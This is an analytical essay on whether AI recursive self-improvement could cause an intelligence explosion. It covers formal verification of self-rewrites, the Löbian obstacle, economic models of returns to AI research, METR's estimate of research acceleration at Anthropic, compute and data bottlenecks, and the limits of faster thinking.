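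The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by how well its descendants perform. The survey presents this as an approximation to Schmidhuber's ideal, in which the value of a rewrite includes the value of the later rewrites it makes possible.

### What Rice's theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out a general test for improvement, but not verified self-improvement, because it allows proofs about particular programs, such as the one about merge sort. An AI can do without a general test by rejecting every rewrite that lacks a valid proof. It would reject some good rewrites, but it would never accept one that broke the specification.

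Yampolskiy sees the theorem as an obstacle for an AI that searches through arbitrary programs and tests each one for intelligence. He grants that programs designed for a specific purpose avoid this obstacle. Schmidhuber adds that the theorem concerns behaviour over infinitely many inputs, whereas a real machine receives only a limited number in its lifetime.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) applies the theorem to self-modification in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. The paper argues that no algorithm can always determine whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next rewrite. It allows that a verifier can check one fixed system at a time, so a self-improving AI could obtain a new proof for each version before switching to it. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality, since the AI has to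 give up every rewrite it cannot prove safe. How much this would slow the AI down depends on how many useful rewrites it can prove safe.

### Trusting a successor's reasoning

A different problem arises when an AI has to trust proofs that its successor has not yet found. Suppose an AI takes an action only when it can prove, in a logical system T, that the action is safe. To build a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs faster, the AI needs a general principle that any action T proves safe is in fact safe, because it can't check all the successor's proofs in advance.

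Löb's theorem makes this principle unavailable. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that if a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. A system that could do this for every statement would therefore prove everything, including falsehoods. For example, since 0 = 1 is false, "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" means that T never proves 0 = 1, and so that T is consistent. But Gödel showed that a consistent system capable of ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

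The AI could give its successor a weaker logical system that the AI's own system, T, can prove sound, but the next successor would need an even weaker one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) discusses this "Löbian obstacle", which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described in 2013.

The obstacle does not affect rewrites like that of the sorting routine. If an AI proves that its new code gives the same outputs as the old code, the successor will do what the AI would have done, whether or not their shared reasoning is sound. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests another option, which is to restrict which parts of its source code the AI may rewrite. The part that authorises actions could stay fixed while the part that looks for ideas improves.

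The obstacle may also disappear for an AI that reasons with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit this observation to Stuart Armstrong and add some initial results. One result assumes that success depends on what an agent does, not on how it thinks. Any plan that involves self-modification then has an equally valuable alternative that produces the same outward behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

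Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent chooses its whole future behaviour at once, whereas a parent should be able to trust a successor whose choices it can't predict. The result also concerns whether an AI would keep its present properties, not whether a rewrite would make it more capable. Today's leading AI systems do not choose their actions by proving them safe, so for now the Löbian obstacle is a problem for a hypothetical design.

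### No specification for "more intelligent"

The lack of a specification for improved intelligence is a more serious limit. Yampolskiy notes that solving the same problems faster has a fairly clear meaning, but asks how to compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker. An AI improving its general intelligence would also have to test for intelligence above its own level, which he considers an unsolved problem.

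Schmidhuber gives the machine a utility function instead of defining intelligence, so the claim that a rewrite is better has a precise meaning. But the proof of that claim depends on axioms about the outside world, and if one of them is false, a valid proof can lead the machine to adopt a harmful rewrite. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objects that the axioms include arbitrary assumptions about how probable different observations are, so the proof is no more reliable than a statistical calculation.

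Language models add another difficulty, because nobody has a formal specification of what counts as a good answer to every question a person might ask. Even with one, a proof would have to connect it to the model's weights, and nobody understands the weights well enough to write such a proof.

An AI could at least guarantee that it doesn't get much worse at problems whose answers are easy to check. It could run its old and new problem solvers side by side, give each half the computing time, and return the first answer that passes the check. Apart from the time spent checking, it would provably solve everything the old solver could in at most twice the time. Only experiments could show whether the new solver solves any problems the old one couldn't.

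### AI-written proofs by late 2026

Formal verification used to take too much work to be practical for most software. The usual example is seL4, an operating-system core, or kernel, with about 8,700 lines of C code. Researchers in Australia finished proving it correct in 2009. It took about two person-years to design and write, and about 20 to verify, including work on the necessary tools. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), verified software is now used in cryptography, kernels and compilers but is still rare elsewhere.

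AI changed this quickly during 2026. In February, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, wrote in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that AI could not yet prove the correctness of a compiler like Carlini's. A month later, in *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (2026), he described a smaller success, in which ten agents spent a weekend building a small programming language with five verified compiler optimisations. The project had 52 theorems and about 7,400 lines, none of them written by de Moura.

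By July, agents could prove large numbers of individual statements. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 all 318 targeted lemmas (intermediate theorems) in a library called reglang. The agent proved all of them without help from a human expert, whereas earlier language-model provers had proved barely one in eight.

The benchmark *Vero* (August 2026) tests whether AI agents can write both the code and the proofs for 43 projects with several modules each. The strongest system completed 27, and every system tested failed on the same ten. The agents had more trouble organising a whole project than proving individual statements, so software complexity limits verification as well as programming. The benchmark doesn't test whether agents can update proofs as a program changes, which a self-improving AI would have to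 do constantly.

Two much larger projects followed in the autumn. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), or almost 1.5 million per library. The seL4 proof had about 200,000 lines, though it covered everything the kernel does and not just selected security properties.

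In November Google DeepMind verified security properties of code for the messaging service Signal, working from the instructions that the processor runs. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 6.5 million lines of proof, while *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) says only "more than three million". People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents then found the proofs on their own. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the work covered a small program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library.

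The Signal proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules, which people have to trust. An error there could make millions of lines of valid proof irrelevant. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that writing specifications has become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce. They describe how Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize one of the company's programs, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They call this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it does not settle whether the code is correct, because a proof applies only to the formal model and specification.

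### Which improvements can be proved

An AI can most easily prove that a change makes a program take fewer steps without changing its behaviour. This is harder for code that trains neural networks, because computers round the results of arithmetic. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 if the computer adds the first two numbers first, and to 0.6 if it adds the last two first. Faster training code often adds numbers in a different order, so its specification has to allow a margin of error. Running time also depends on the processor and memory, so engineers normally measure it.

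| Change | What a proof can establish | What needs a test |
|---|---|---|
| Faster sorting routine | The output is always the same | Running time on a real machine |
| Faster training arithmetic | The error stays within a set margin | Whether the trained model is as good |
| New training method | The code carries out the method as specified | Whether the method produces a better model |
| New weights | A few narrow, precisely stated properties | Whether the model reasons better |

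Verification could therefore let an AI rewrite much of its ordinary code quickly and with little risk, without waiting for human review. But the AI would still have to train and test each successor to find out whether it reasoned better.

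## Whether software improvements speed up further improvements

An AI can improve its software faster than people can without starting an intelligence explosion. For the AI to reach a hundredfold gain quickly, each improvement has to help it find the next, and this help has to grow faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

### Diminishing returns in chess

The computer scientist Ed Felten described how the process could fall short in a January 2018 post for Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy. From the 1980s onwards, the Elo ratings of the best chess programs rose in almost a straight line, while computing power and the performance of chess algorithms grew exponentially. Each doubling of the inputs therefore added roughly the same number of rating points.

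Felten asked what would happen if designing intelligent machines had the same pattern of returns. Suppose that a machine's intelligence, I, grows at a rate proportional to log I. A rise from 1,000 to 2,000 then increases the rate of progress by only 10 per cent. The next doubling, from 2,000 to 4,000, requires twice the gain and takes about 1.8 times as long.

Reaching a large value I takes a time T of roughly I / log I, because log I is nearly constant for most of the way, so I ≈ T log I. For very large values, the ratio of log I to log T is close to 1, so I grows roughly like T log T. This is only slightly faster than linear growth and far from an explosion. For example, doubling T from 1,000 to 2,000 multiplies T log T by 2.2, where linear growth would double it.

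Felten thought it very plausible that machine design has such returns, but said nobody can know for sure. The chess evidence also depends on the Elo scale, which is logarithmic; the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of winning. Chess ratings do not measure how much sooner a better designer finds the next improvement, which is what matters for an intelligence explosion. Felten's example refutes Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the returns to AI research remain to be measured.

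### The condition for acceleration

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out how large those returns would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or chips.

They measure software by its algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. For example, the compute needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so algorithmic efficiency by that measure rose 700-fold.

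Let A be algorithmic efficiency, and let the rate of improvement be the amount that researchers add to A each month. The percentage growth rate of A is the rate of improvement divided by A. When A rises by 1 per cent, the percentage growth rate rises if the rate of improvement increases by more than 1 per cent, stays the same if it increases by exactly 1 per cent, and falls if it increases by less. Economists call this percentage response to a 1 per cent rise in A an elasticity, so the percentage growth rate rises only if the elasticity is above 1.

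A higher A affects the rate of improvement in two ways. It has a direct effect, because past discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder for the same researchers to find. It also has an effect through AI, because better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps with the research. To get the size of the second effect, multiply its two steps. If 1 per cent more efficiency makes AI 2 per cent more capable, and 1 per cent more capability raises the rate of improvement by 0.25 per cent, the effect through AI is 2 × 0.25, or 0.5. The condition for acceleration is then:

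```
direct effect + effect through AI > 1
```

The table uses invented values and assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| Direct effect | Effect through AI | Sum | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 7% longer | 13.9 years |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | The same | 10 years |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 7% shorter | 7.5 years |

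A small difference in the feedback decides whether progress slows down or speeds up. If the values in the last row never changed, efficiency would become infinite after 14.9 years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, a far stricter standard than Loosemore and Goertzel's thousandfold rise. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand in every row, including the one that fails the condition. Efficiency is not the same as the rate of discovery, but failing the condition does not rule out a large rise within a century.

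The elasticities can also change. Suppose that training has two steps that each use half the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step eventually needed no compute, efficiency would only double, so the acceleration would be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most with the parts of model training where results are easy to check.

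### How close AI research is to the threshold

To see whether real AI research meets the condition, the economists rearrange it into three factors whose product must exceed 1.

The first is the ratio of growth in efficiency to growth in research effort. They put this at about 1, because estimates suggest that algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year while staff and computing power have also roughly tripled.

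The second is how much efficiency raises capability, which the economists measure on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. A model gains about 6.5 points each time its training compute grows by a factor of 2.7, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. Raising a model's score by one point therefore requires an efficiency gain of about 15 per cent.

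The third factor is how much each gain in capability adds to research effort. Almost no data exist on this, but the other two factors determine how large it has to be. After a 15 per cent gain in efficiency, research needs about 15 per cent more effort to keep up the same pace. The loop accelerates on its own only if the extra point of capability adds more effort than that. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, for example, so switching to it would have to raise the productivity of Anthropic's research by more than about 15 per cent.

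The economists estimate that each point has in fact raised researchers' productivity by about 9 per cent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clearly measurable benefit. Compounded over 16 points, 9 per cent a point matches the estimate by Anthropic's staff that AI now makes researchers four times as productive. At 15 per cent a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

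This calculation could be wrong in either direction. The fourfold estimate is probably too high, and it describes people's own output, while research also depends on chips. But the 9 per cent figure is an average over a period in which the effect was growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Some estimates put the growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If they are right and research effort only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. In a note for METR, two of the nine economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

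### Twice the earlier pace at Anthropic

There is now some outside evidence that progress has sped up. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Its main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

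METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident the acceleration was not due to faster growth in training compute, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

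Anthropic's own estimates were close to this. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said in a public document in August that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed. A private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and acknowledged that the true figure could be higher.

Anthropic was also adding staff and chips while the pace doubled, so the data do not show whether progress would keep speeding up if it stopped adding them. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) expresses the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a "reproduction number", similar to the one epidemiologists use for a disease. This number is the research productivity that better AI could add, multiplied by the fraction that survives testing, review and deployment, and divided by how quickly further progress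 gets harder. If the number is above 1, each gain leads to a larger gain in the next generation of AI, while below 1 the gains die away.

In Burtsev's simplest model, more money or more researchers can speed up progress without changing this number. Progress can therefore be rapid below the threshold, and a system just above it may look ordinary at first. The number for a whole industry can also exceed 1 even if no single company's number does, because companies learn from one another.

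The time it takes to build a successor also limits how fast improvements can speed up. If the reproduction number is 2 and each generation takes six months, the extra gains can at most double every six months, however much research the AI does in between. An explosion is still possible, but the delay makes it hard to achieve one within days or weeks by training new models.

### Forethought's estimates

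The research organisation Forethought has made the most detailed case that software feedback could be strong enough to cause an intelligence explosion. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if AI could do every part of AI research while the amount of computing hardware stayed the same.

Eth and Davidson begin with how fast software has improved. The compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. For language models, training efficiency doubled roughly every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. The cost of running a language model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months, though cheaper hardware and lower profit margins contributed. They settle on a doubling time of six months for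 both training and running efficiency.

Eth and Davidson then compare the growth in software efficiency with the growth in research effort, using the number of researchers as a rough measure of effort. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort to date. If r is above 1, doubling total research effort more than doubles efficiency, so the same hardware can run more than twice as much AI research and progress speeds up. They find that efficiency has probably grown faster than research effort, which puts r above 1.

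About four months later, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a simulation to estimate how large the resulting explosion would be. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) draws each uncertain quantity at random from a range and repeats the calculation many times. The main inputs are:

- **The initial speed-up.** When AI takes over the research, software progress becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8.
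- **The returns.** The value of r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. This gives about a 60 per cent chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump.
- **The distance to the limit.** Software can become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient before it stops improving, and r falls as the limit approaches.

The simulation gives about a 60 per cent chance that the explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it compresses more than ten. Davidson and Houlden assumed that half of recent progress came from hardware, so three years of overall progress in their results means six years of software progress.

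The first result depends only partly on self-sustaining acceleration. At the median initial speed-up of eight, a year delivers eight years of software progress, or four years of overall progress, even if the pace never rises again. Ten years of overall progress in one year requires 20 years of software progress. In most cases, that requires the feedback to continue and the limit to be more than ten orders of magnitude away. Davidson and Houlden think 30 years of overall progress in one year would require a major change of approach.

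The initial speed-up is based partly on opinion. In one survey, five AI researchers estimated how much abundant AI labour would speed up overall progress, and their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times the usual pace. The simulation also starts with far more than a single AI that matches one good researcher. It replaces each human researcher in the company with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies the available thinking by 900. Loosemore and Goertzel would first have to show how one AGI leads to this workforce.

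These figures measure years of AI progress, not the rate of discovery. Davidson and Houlden give a rough conversion, based on an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Six years of progress might increase the number of AI researchers from 30,000 to 30 million, and their thinking speed from 30 to 120 times a person's. Together they would do 4,000 times as much thinking, before counting any improvement in its quality. If the rate of discovery rose in proportion, the increase would exceed Loosemore and Goertzel's thousandfold target.

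### Weak data on the returns

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill criticised estimates of this kind in a 2025 article for the research group Epoch AI. They calculated r for computer vision, for language models and for reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error. Their central estimates were above 1, but the uncertainty was large, and the estimates together ranged from below 1 to above it.

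They traced part of the uncertainty to poor measures of research effort. Counting papers on language models misses work in other fields that language models later used. For example, the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, uses a technique that owes much to computer vision research. Counting only staff and chips at AI companies leaves out academic research. Academic inputs have probably grown more slowly, so including them could raise r.

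The measure of results is no better, because researchers mostly have only an average rate of software progress over several years and have to assume that progress was steady. They also borrow their equation from studies of whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. In an intelligence explosion, AI labour would grow by orders of magnitude in a few years. The equation also treats better AI as more researchers, although infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably discover very little.

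Ho and Whitfill wanted experiments, such as randomly assigning research teams different compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Until someone runs them, a median of 1.2 for r is only weak evidence that the true value exceeds 1, though Ho and Whitfill did not conclude that an explosion is unlikely.

### Compute for experiments

The largest disagreement is over what happens when the number of AI researchers grows but their supply of chips does not. A new training method may look good in a small network but fail in a large one, so researchers have to test it at scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other training that did not directly produce its released models.

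How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. At one extreme, every discovery needs a fixed amount of both, so a fixed supply of chips would limit what even a million AI researchers could discover, and the feedback would stop whatever the value of r. At the other extreme, enough thinking can make up for almost any shortage of experiments.

Ho and Whitfill consider a case in between, in which more thinking always helps but has a limited effect by itself. They estimate that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute and one-third on labour. If these shares reflect how much each contributes, holding compute fixed cuts r to a third of its value. All of their central estimates of r then fall below 1.

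Davidson and Houlden already adjusted their median of 1.2 for scarce compute, so it would be wrong to divide it by three again. They give more weight to thinking, and also count the benefit of AI becoming more intelligent, not just more numerous. In interviews they mention, researchers expected that a tenth of the compute would slow progress by only 40 per cent. If two-thirds of research output depended on compute, and progress were proportional to output, progress would slow by almost 80 per cent.

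Better judgement can reduce the need for experiments by helping researchers test ideas at a smaller scale, stop failing runs early or fix bugs before they waste a week of computing. Forethought adds that past efficiency gains have also reduced the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments as software improves. But if researchers respond by testing larger models, computing becomes scarce again.

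Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle the question by studying how AI companies responded to changes in the relative price of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. Even with plenty of chips, researchers would have to wait for some experiments to finish. The economist Phil Trammell has included this limit in a model of parallel research.

In practice, the number of chips will not stay fixed, because more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips. The economists extend their condition to include this loop. The loop makes acceleration more likely but slower, because chips, power stations and data centres take time to build. The economists note that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

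### Gains that need larger training runs

Some software improvements are also worth little without more compute for the final training run. In February 2026 Ho reviewed the evidence on software progress for Epoch AI, including a study that compared the Transformer with an older network design, the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10^15 arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient in one of 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating the trend to 10^23 operations makes the Transformer more than 20,000 times as efficient, although the largest run in the study used only about 1/100,000 as many operations.

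Most of this gain came from two changes, the move to the Transformer and a better balance between the size of a network and the amount of data used to train it. Software may therefore have kept improving mostly because a few old discoveries became more useful as companies trained larger models, rather than because of a steady series of new ones.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the consequence with an extreme example. Suppose capability equals training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, but efficiency above the level of compute has no effect. With compute at 100, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising it further has no effect until compute also grows. Real limits are probably less sharp, but an AI with fixed hardware could discover excellent algorithms and be unable to benefit from them.

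Larger training runs do not explain all recent progress. Writing for Epoch AI, Ho notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data probably explains the improvement more than the growing benefit of a few old designs does.

The doubled pace at Anthropic supports the same conclusion, since METR did not attribute it to faster growth in training compute. Neither case shows how far software could improve if training compute stopped growing.

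### Better data

Much software progress may come from data instead of algorithms. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. Ho's best guess is that software efficiency rises about tenfold a year, which implies a nearly millionfold gain over that period. The two models' designs do not look different enough to explain a gain that large.

The training data changed much more. Early language models learned from largely unfiltered web pages, while recent ones use carefully filtered text, examples written by other AI models, and automatically scored practice tasks. In distillation, a small model learns from a larger model's answers. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability and took only 3 per cent as much compute to train.

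The distillation figure overstates how much an AI could improve itself, however, because it leaves out the resources needed for the teacher model. The most capable AI in the world has no better model to learn from.

Other kinds of data could weaken or strengthen the feedback. If progress depends on examples from human experts, AI research cannot go much faster than people can supply them. But an AI could produce large amounts of its own training data by writing practice tasks in mathematics or programming and checking the answers automatically. This is much harder in subjects such as history or management, where no program can mark the answers. An acceleration driven by automatically checked tasks might therefore be what Cunningham and colleagues call "narrow", making AI better at optimising algorithms but not at most other work.

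According to Ho, faster software progress than earlier studies assumed would raise r several-fold, but the dependence on training compute would lower it. Overall, he became more sceptical of a software intelligence explosion, but put the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year at about 15 per cent.

### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is improving AI but expects progress to look more linear than exponential. He calls this "lossy self-improvement" in Interconnects. He argues that an explosion needs a loop in which models can keep producing better models, each generation improves more than the last, and friction does not use up the gains. He thinks friction will grow with the number of agents and the amount of compute.

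One source of friction is the difficulty of directing many agents at once. A researcher gains a lot from having three or four agents work on different parts of a problem. Some people can use 30 or 40, but Lambert doubts that many could think of 300 useful tasks a day, and he expects AI models to have the same problem. Another source of friction is that people will keep deciding which projects get expensive compute. The last stage of training is also hard to automate, in his experience, because more than 90 per cent of the difficulty lies in the final 1 to 3 per cent of performance, which researchers must gain without making the model worse at something else.

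METR later found that Anthropic's pace had doubled, which does not look like linear progress. But the finding covers only about a year and concerns well-specified tasks, on which Lambert also expected rapid gains. The main test of his argument is whether AI can take over the judgement he expects to remain the bottleneck.

### Evidence on research judgement

Anthropic tested one part of this judgement using real sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems. It selected 129 moments when the researcher took an unproductive direction. Several Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

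Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview won 64 per cent. The improvement between the models is more informative than either score. Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when the researchers went wrong, so the scores do not show that Mythos Preview had better judgement than they did. On another 127 occasions, when the researcher's next step was strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time.

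Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, takes a broader approach and estimates that Claude was leading about 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a news report in Chinese, explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into several hundred categories. Claude investigated how people and AI did the work in each category, and a separate Claude model rated that work on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

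An AI counts as leading a task when it does most of the work from general instructions while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, but Claude did none of it fully autonomously. The rise was rapid, though the ratings come from the same family of models that they assess. The 26 per cent that Claude led is also a share of the work, not of the progress. If those tasks had taken a quarter of everyone's time, finishing them instantly would have made the whole process only about a third faster.

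Other tests give mixed results. Recent models generally beat people at optimisation problems, as in Anthropic's speed tests, but Cunningham and colleagues note that the models solve few complex debugging problems.

The economists also cite two studies of AI's ability to do research. In a 2025 study with more than 100 language-processing researchers, Chenglei Si and colleagues found that AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones. But Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra found weaknesses in both judgement and execution when language models attempted research on their own. The second result matters more for self-improvement, because an idea that looks good may still fail in practice.

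Anthropic argues that AI can accelerate progress even without excellent judgement. It says that major ideas such as the Transformer come years apart, and that most advances in between come from making something larger, finding out what breaks and fixing it. People could choose directions, a single-digit percentage of the work, while Claude does the rest.

This would be a large gain, but Amdahl's law limits it. If people still did 5 per cent of the work at their old pace, research could become at most 20 times as fast, even if AI did the rest instantly. A hundredfold gain would require their share to fall to 1 per cent or less. Loosemore and Goertzel assume a human-level AGI that understands itself. Such an AGI could take over the remaining human work, and its progress would then depend on how much it could discover with the available chips and data.

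## What a human-level AI could do by thinking a thousand times faster

If software stays hard to improve, Loosemore and Goertzel's argument relies on faster hardware instead. If such hardware let a self-understanding, human-level AGI think a thousand times as fast as a good researcher while reasoning no better than one, the AGI would get through a thousand years of thought in a year. Whether it would also make a thousand years' worth of discoveries depends on how much of research is thinking.

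### Speed and depth of thought

Chalmers distinguishes speed explosions from intelligence explosions, but he combines them in a variant of the doubling argument he traces to Solomonoff. Each machine still spends two years of its own thinking time building a successor that is twice as fast, but the successor is also 10 per cent more intelligent. After ten generations the machines are 1,024 times as fast as the first but only about 2.6 times as intelligent. The fallback relies on the gain in speed and doesn't need the gain in intelligence.

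The effect of a gain in speed also depends on what else speeds up. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter imagined a virtual world whose inhabitants are intelligent programs. If extra computing power speeds up the inhabitants and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice no change, because everything they do takes as many of their own days as before. If they can see the outside world, it appears to slow down, but the people in it seem no less intelligent.

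If only the thinker speeds up, it receives less information for each hour of its own thought but has longer to reflect on each observation. Hutter expects its decisions to improve, though he suspects anyone can do only so much with a limited amount of information. Speeding up only the surroundings gives the thinker more information per decision and less time to consider it.

Loosemore and Goertzel measure an explosion by discoveries per calendar year, so they could count the uniformly accelerated world as one. Its inhabitants would produce a thousand years of mathematics in one year by outside clocks, without becoming any cleverer. But an AGI in a laboratory would be more like Hutter's lone fast thinker, because chemical reactions, suppliers and human colleagues would keep their old pace.

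Extra time can also improve the quality of thinking somewhat. A chess player with a thousand minutes for a move plays better than one with a single minute, because the player can examine more replies and catch mistakes. Hutter points out that many AI methods also give better answers the longer they run. On realistic learning problems, however, their answers stop improving before they reach the best possible one, and in a game as simple as noughts and crosses, a player who already plays perfectly gains nothing from speed. He also observes that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, so speed does not explain every difference in intelligence.

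Hutter suggests that if intelligence has an upper limit and people are not far below it, they could play back a much faster society in slow motion and understand what was going on. Similarly, if an AGI had gained only speed, a good researcher could follow every step of its reasoning, given a thousand times as long. If the AGI had also gained depth, slowing down a recording of its work might not help.

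### Returns on speed

The main reason to expect a lot from speed is that discoveries depend on earlier discoveries. For example, nobody could have invented the transistor before someone discovered electricity. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky called the capacity for events to happen one after another "serial causal depth", and argued that it accounts for most of the difference between the eleventh century and the twenty-first.

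A neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, so whatever a person does in one second takes no more than about 100 steps in sequence, even though billions of neurons work in parallel. A processor from 2013 could carry out about 10^14 sequential steps in a day. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, making a new statement every five seconds, they would have made about 10^12 statements. A processor's step is much simpler than a statement, so these numbers do not measure how much thinking a computer can do, but they do suggest that a mind running on a computer need not be as slow as a brain.

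Yudkowsky also thought that science gains much more from extra time than from extra scientists. The number of scientists rose enormously during the twentieth century, but he saw no sign that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. Similarly, Intel had not hired twice as many researchers to bring out new chips twice as fast. If he is right, one researcher who thinks ten times as fast would advance science more than ten who think at the usual speed.

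The evidence for this is fairly weak. Yudkowsky admitted that he knew most sciences only from a distance, and progress is hard to compare between periods. He also thought the most likely explanation was that human institutions make poor use of additional scientists. A large group of AIs might not have that problem, so adding more AIs could help more than adding human scientists has.

By 2013 Yudkowsky doubted that faster hardware would be a key continuing factor in an intelligence explosion, although he had once based his own argument on it. He expected better algorithms to matter more, partly because they would let an AI reach the same thought in fewer steps. That speedup does little to support the fallback, which has to work even if better algorithms are out of reach.

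### Relativity in a day and Windows XP in a century

Loosemore and Goertzel illustrate a thousandfold speedup with an AGI that goes from school physics to relativity in a day. Special relativity fits their argument well, because Einstein worked from theories and measurements already published. General relativity is a weaker example because, although Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, astronomers had to wait for the eclipse of May 1919 to measure how far the Sun bends starlight. An AGI at this speed would have had 3,500 years of thinking time in those three and a half years, but it would still have had to wait for the eclipse.

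In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, Ted Chiang imagined an AI as capable as an average human programmer, running a hundred times as fast for a year. This is like locking a programmer in a room for a century with a single task. At 1,000 lines of working code a day, a rate Chiang called prodigious, the programmer would have almost enough time to write Windows XP, with its reported 45 million lines. He considered this impressive but far from enough to write a more intelligent AI. That would require a major research breakthrough, which an average programmer might never make.

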